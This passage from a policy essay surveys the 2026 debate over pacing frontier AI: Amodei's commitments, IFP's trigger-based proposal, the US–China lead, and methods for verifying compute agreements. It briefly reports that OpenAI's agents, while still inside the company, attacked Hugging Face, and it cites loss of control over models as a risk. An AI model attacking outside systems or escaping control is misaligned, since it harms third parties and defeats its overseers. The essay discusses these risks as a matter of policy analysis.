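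Amodei's plan has three stages. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, says this includes badges, company laptops and the right to publish without Anthropic's editing, although the company could black out sensitive passages. In the second stage, democratic countries would coordinate the standards their companies follow. The third would bring in China, and Amodei himself sounded doubtful about it.

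In a later essay, Amodei said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that the dangerous period will last six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, less than a quarter of the shorter delay Amodei had hoped for. Even that overstates the effect, because the company can keep using the previous model for the research in the meantime. Amodei did call the commitment a small first step and an experiment, and it may at least show whether a company can keep to such a rule.

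### Pacing with a trigger

IFP wrote its report in response to the July letter, and its staff made the same case on Noah Smith's blog. In *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement*, Fist and Khan say that "pacing" is vague and that slowing frontier AI would be a drastic step. But they think automated AI research could bring serious risks, such as engineered viruses that arrive before anyone has a defence, models that escape control, and one company gaining far more power than everyone else. They also expect that if the government has prepared nothing better, a frightened public will demand something cruder, like a ban on data centres.

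They therefore want experts to decide which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move people and computers out of that research. The company could use them instead to serve more customers, build applied tools like AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), or make further automation safer.

The agreed limit might, for example, be AI doing 90% of a company's research with no human review. A company that passed it might move a third of its research computers to finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. Its next model would arrive later, but its customers would keep what they already had. Fist and Khan think AI could still improve faster under such a rule than it does today.

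In a second post, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, give five tests for anything the government does now. It should

- target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm,
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible,
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger turns out to be small,
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and
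- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The first and last tests are close to Crawford's rule. The third explains why IFP, like Crawford, strongly favours general defences. For instance, it wants $80 million a year for an early-warning system for new pathogens, which would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus.

The fourth test addresses a problem that Crawford's list leaves out. Voluntary caution puts the most careful company at a disadvantage, so a rule that binds every company may be fairer to that company than no rule.

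A trigger also lets people with different forecasts support the same policy. Ramez Naam, who is sceptical about runaway self-improvement, estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, a limit set at that point would never take effect and would do almost no harm. People who think he is wrong can support the same limit because it would apply when it is needed.

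But nobody has yet agreed on the limit, and the evidence is already changing. In August, IFP could fairly say the data conflicted. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its models had begun to improve faster, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that by November, METR had found Anthropic's models improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years. If officials had set the limit at a doubling, they would have had to decide whether this finding counted.

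They would also have had trouble checking it. IFP thinks the law should require companies to disclose how they manage risks, but not how much of their research AI does, which is the information a trigger based on automation needs. IFP could fix this by adding a few confidential figures to the reports it already wants the government to receive.

Fist and Khan are also unclear about what would make a company comply. They talk about "incentivizing" a shift of resources, and IFP suggests contracts that subsidise safety work. A subsidy large enough to make a leading company give up its fastest route to a better model would be very expensive. Without one, the government would probably have to require the shift by law. IFP's writers say they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if regulation goes wrong.

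### How other writers responded

Noah Smith published both posts but hasn't taken a side on pacing. In his introduction to the first, he says there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two, by designing "superviruses" for a cult, a lone individual or its own use. He thinks a slowdown might allow time to improve alignment and security around biology labs, and he generally trusts IFP's judgement.

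A rule about self-improvement may not be enough to address Smith's fears. He wrote in September that he is agnostic about a runaway explosion and expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. If ordinary progress will produce a model that can design a supervirus, limiting automated research would only delay it. Smith's fear is a better argument for screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling respirators, both of which IFP recommends.

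Pethokoukis favours continued progress and had long doubted that government would do much to delay it. Pethokoukis (2026) gives his reasons in *FP! Week In Review #43*: the weak record of social media regulation, AI's enormous promise, political polarisation, the Trump administration's inability to carry out a large governance project, and competition with China. Most of these concern whether a slowdown is likely rather than whether it would be a good idea.

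The July letter made him less sure. He wondered whether the letter, the hack and the backlash against data centres might together produce an intentional slowdown. He suggested that forecasters might have expected one all along, which could explain why forecasts on the websites Metaculus and Kalshi had been moving the arrival of human-level AI later despite rapid progress. They may also have had other reasons, such as doubts about how well progress in mathematics and coding carries over to other work.

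Other well-known writers in the movement have said things that are easy to mistake for a position on pacing. A week after Amodei's essay, Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, reproduced without comment a long, frightened passage by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Tabarrok 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). In it, Aaronson says that the singularity has begun and that Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Tabarrok evidently thought his readers should see the passage, but posting it doesn't show that he shares Aaronson's alarm, let alone that he endorses a policy.

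Yglesias wrote in the same month that resources now used for AI wouldn't otherwise sit idle. Electricians who aren't wiring a data centre can wire something else. He wasn't writing about pacing, but his point weakens one economic objection to slowing down. It doesn't deal with Smith's fear of a stock market crash.

Dean Ball, who spoke at the 2025 Abundance conference and now works for OpenAI, is much more explicit. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he supports laws worldwide to keep people in real control of how companies develop AI. He thinks handing that control to AI is a bad idea, however useful AI may be. But he thinks this danger is narrow, and that campaigners have begun to treat any use of AI in AI research as a disease. He compares them to environmentalists who started by opposing carbon emissions and ended up opposing energy use in general.

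His distinction is useful, because a company can use AI to write most of its code while people still choose the goals and check the results. It's harder to say where one situation turns into the other. If AI writes code faster than people can read it, people may keep the authority to reject a change without knowing when they should. Ball also has an obvious interest in the matter, though he says he speaks only for himself. He reports that sceptics of METR's November finding objected to how much data Anthropic had blacked out, and noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

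Venkatesh Rao, a writer from outside progress studies and abundance politics, argues for pacing as a way to go faster. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao 2026) adapts a saying popular with soldiers: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." The original saying means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time than they saved. Suppose one AI company works at full speed but loses three months a year to accidents and the investigations that follow, while another works at 85% of full speed without interruption. The first makes nine months of progress in a year and the second makes just over ten. Such interruptions do happen, as when OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for more than two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold. But three months a year is a lot to lose, and even then pacing at 85% would have to prevent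 more than half of the lost time to be worth it on speed alone.

### If America slows down and China doesn't

Cowen's main objection to slowing AI is that America's enemies won't do the same, and he doubts that any international agreement can be reached. His argument holds only if Chinese companies could overtake American ones during the slowdown and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the slowdown would reduce.

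Amodei accepts part of this. Qubit says he wants a slowdown only as large as the American lead allows, because he considers a Chinese lead a serious threat to national security. But the American lead is short. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates it at six or seven months, and IFP at around eight.

An example shows how little room American companies have to slow down. Suppose they are seven months ahead, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and the Americans then drop to half speed. The table shows when China would catch up and how far behind their original schedule the Americans would be by then.

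| Speed of Chinese companies | Time until China catches up | Delay to American AI by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| 60% | Nearly 6 years | Nearly 3 years |
| Half | Never | No limit |

If China keeps going at full speed, the Americans can gain at most seven months by slowing down. A gentler slowdown would last longer but gain the same amount of time. Amodei's extra year or two is therefore possible within the American lead only if Chinese progress falls to about 65% to 80% of its present speed, or if the lead grows.

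ChinaTalk argues that Chinese progress would indeed slow, because so much of it depends on American work. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding close behind the leader to face less wind. They can copy methods that Americans have shown to work, and they can train their models on the answers of American models, which is called distillation. According to Qubit, Anthropic claims that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba tried to copy Claude's abilities through 151 million interactions. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

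The effect is clearest if American companies keep building models but release each one, say, six months later. Chinese companies then get everything they copy from it six months later too, so the true gap between the two countries may hardly change. But delaying releases does nothing to reduce dangers inside the companies, and OpenAI's agents were still inside the company when they attacked Hugging Face.

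Cutting the computing power for research would deal better with those dangers, but ChinaTalk expects it to shrink the American lead. It probably wouldn't eliminate the lead, because each advance takes several times more computing power than the last. If the amount needed for the best models quadruples every year, a company that gives up half of its computers falls six months behind schedule and can then continue at the old pace.

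Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, assumes that slowing AI R&D is good for safety and thinks the United States can do it without losing its lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which he considers a multiyear advantage worth far more than a few months' lead in research. A limit on research would still let American companies use that computing power to serve businesses and the government.

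This also explains why IFP is enthusiastic about export controls. IFP and Amodei both want stricter limits on selling AI chips and the machines that make them. One reader of Fist and Khan's post objected that extending America's lead seems to contradict slowing down. The two can be compatible, because the lead in chips can grow while companies do less of the riskiest research. But a government that talks constantly about its lead may find it hard to tell its companies not to use that lead. Export controls are also a kind of licensing for chips sold to foreign buyers, so people who share Crawford's dislike of licences have to decide whether to make an exception.

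Cowen's second premise depends on what the danger is. Who leads matters enormously if the worst risk is that a rival uses powerful AI to dominate other countries, but if the worst risk is that nobody can control the most powerful systems, an American company gains nothing by building one first and losing control of it. Most people in this debate worry about both risks, so they have to compare them, which they can't do just by pointing out that China won't stop.

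### Whether anyone could check an agreement

Many supporters of a pause never wanted America to stop alone. In Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, monitored agreement with China, and an opponent keeps replying that America can't stop by itself. Under the supporter's plan, the two countries would agree in advance on which warning signs would start a pause and which safeguards would end it. Each would monitor the other's data centres, and people could keep using existing AI during the pause.

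The opponent in the dialogue is a caricature, and Cowen's doubt about whether an agreement can be reached deserves a better answer than the dialogue gives. The first reactions to Amodei's essay tend to support Cowen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins." The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly. That charge may have some basis, since Amodei's plan includes keeping advanced chips from China.

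Even willing governments would struggle to check on each other at present. IFP says they would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down. It describes several better methods that engineers are working on:

- meters that record how much power a data centre draws, which gives a rough idea of what its computers are doing
- secure parts inside chips that can confirm how someone has used them
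- spot checks that run a small sample of the work again to see whether the results match what the other side reported
- an AI inspector that both sides trust, which looks at secret data, reports only whether anyone has broken the agreement, and then wipes its memory

None of these is ready, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people work on them. They would also be useless against a data centre that nobody knew about, so IFP wants intelligence agencies involved. To speed up the work, it proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about how to use their computers and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching cheats.

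IFP warns that without verification technology, "pacing" could amount to a pause, because governments would have to forbid whole categories of activity that they couldn't tell apart. That gives people who want AI to advance a good reason to fund verification now. The technology would allow a narrow agreement where the alternative might be a broad one, and funding it commits nobody to signing either.

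### Positions and dates

The table includes dates because these writers said much of what they have said about precautions before the events of 2026. An empty cell doesn't mean the writer has no view.

| | Testing and disclosure | Standards or approval before release | Slowing frontier AI | A ban on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crawford** | For testing and monitoring (2024) | Against an approval agency and licences (2024) | Wary of general calls to slow down (2024) | |
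| **Klein** | For liability that would force thorough testing (2023) | For, including interpretability (2023) | For, through higher standards (2023) | |
| **IFP** | For legal disclosure of risks and incidents (2026) | Against any regulator likely to be misused (2026) | Prepare now, act if research passes a danger level (2026) | Against (2026) |
| **Cowen** | | | Against, because rivals won't slow down (2026) | |
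| **Pethokoukis** | | | Favours continued progress (2026) | |
| **Smith** | | | Undecided (2026) | Against (2026) |
| **Yglesias** | | | | Against, if the builder protects electricity customers (2026) |
| **Ball** | | | For laws that keep people in control, wary of wider limits (2026) | |
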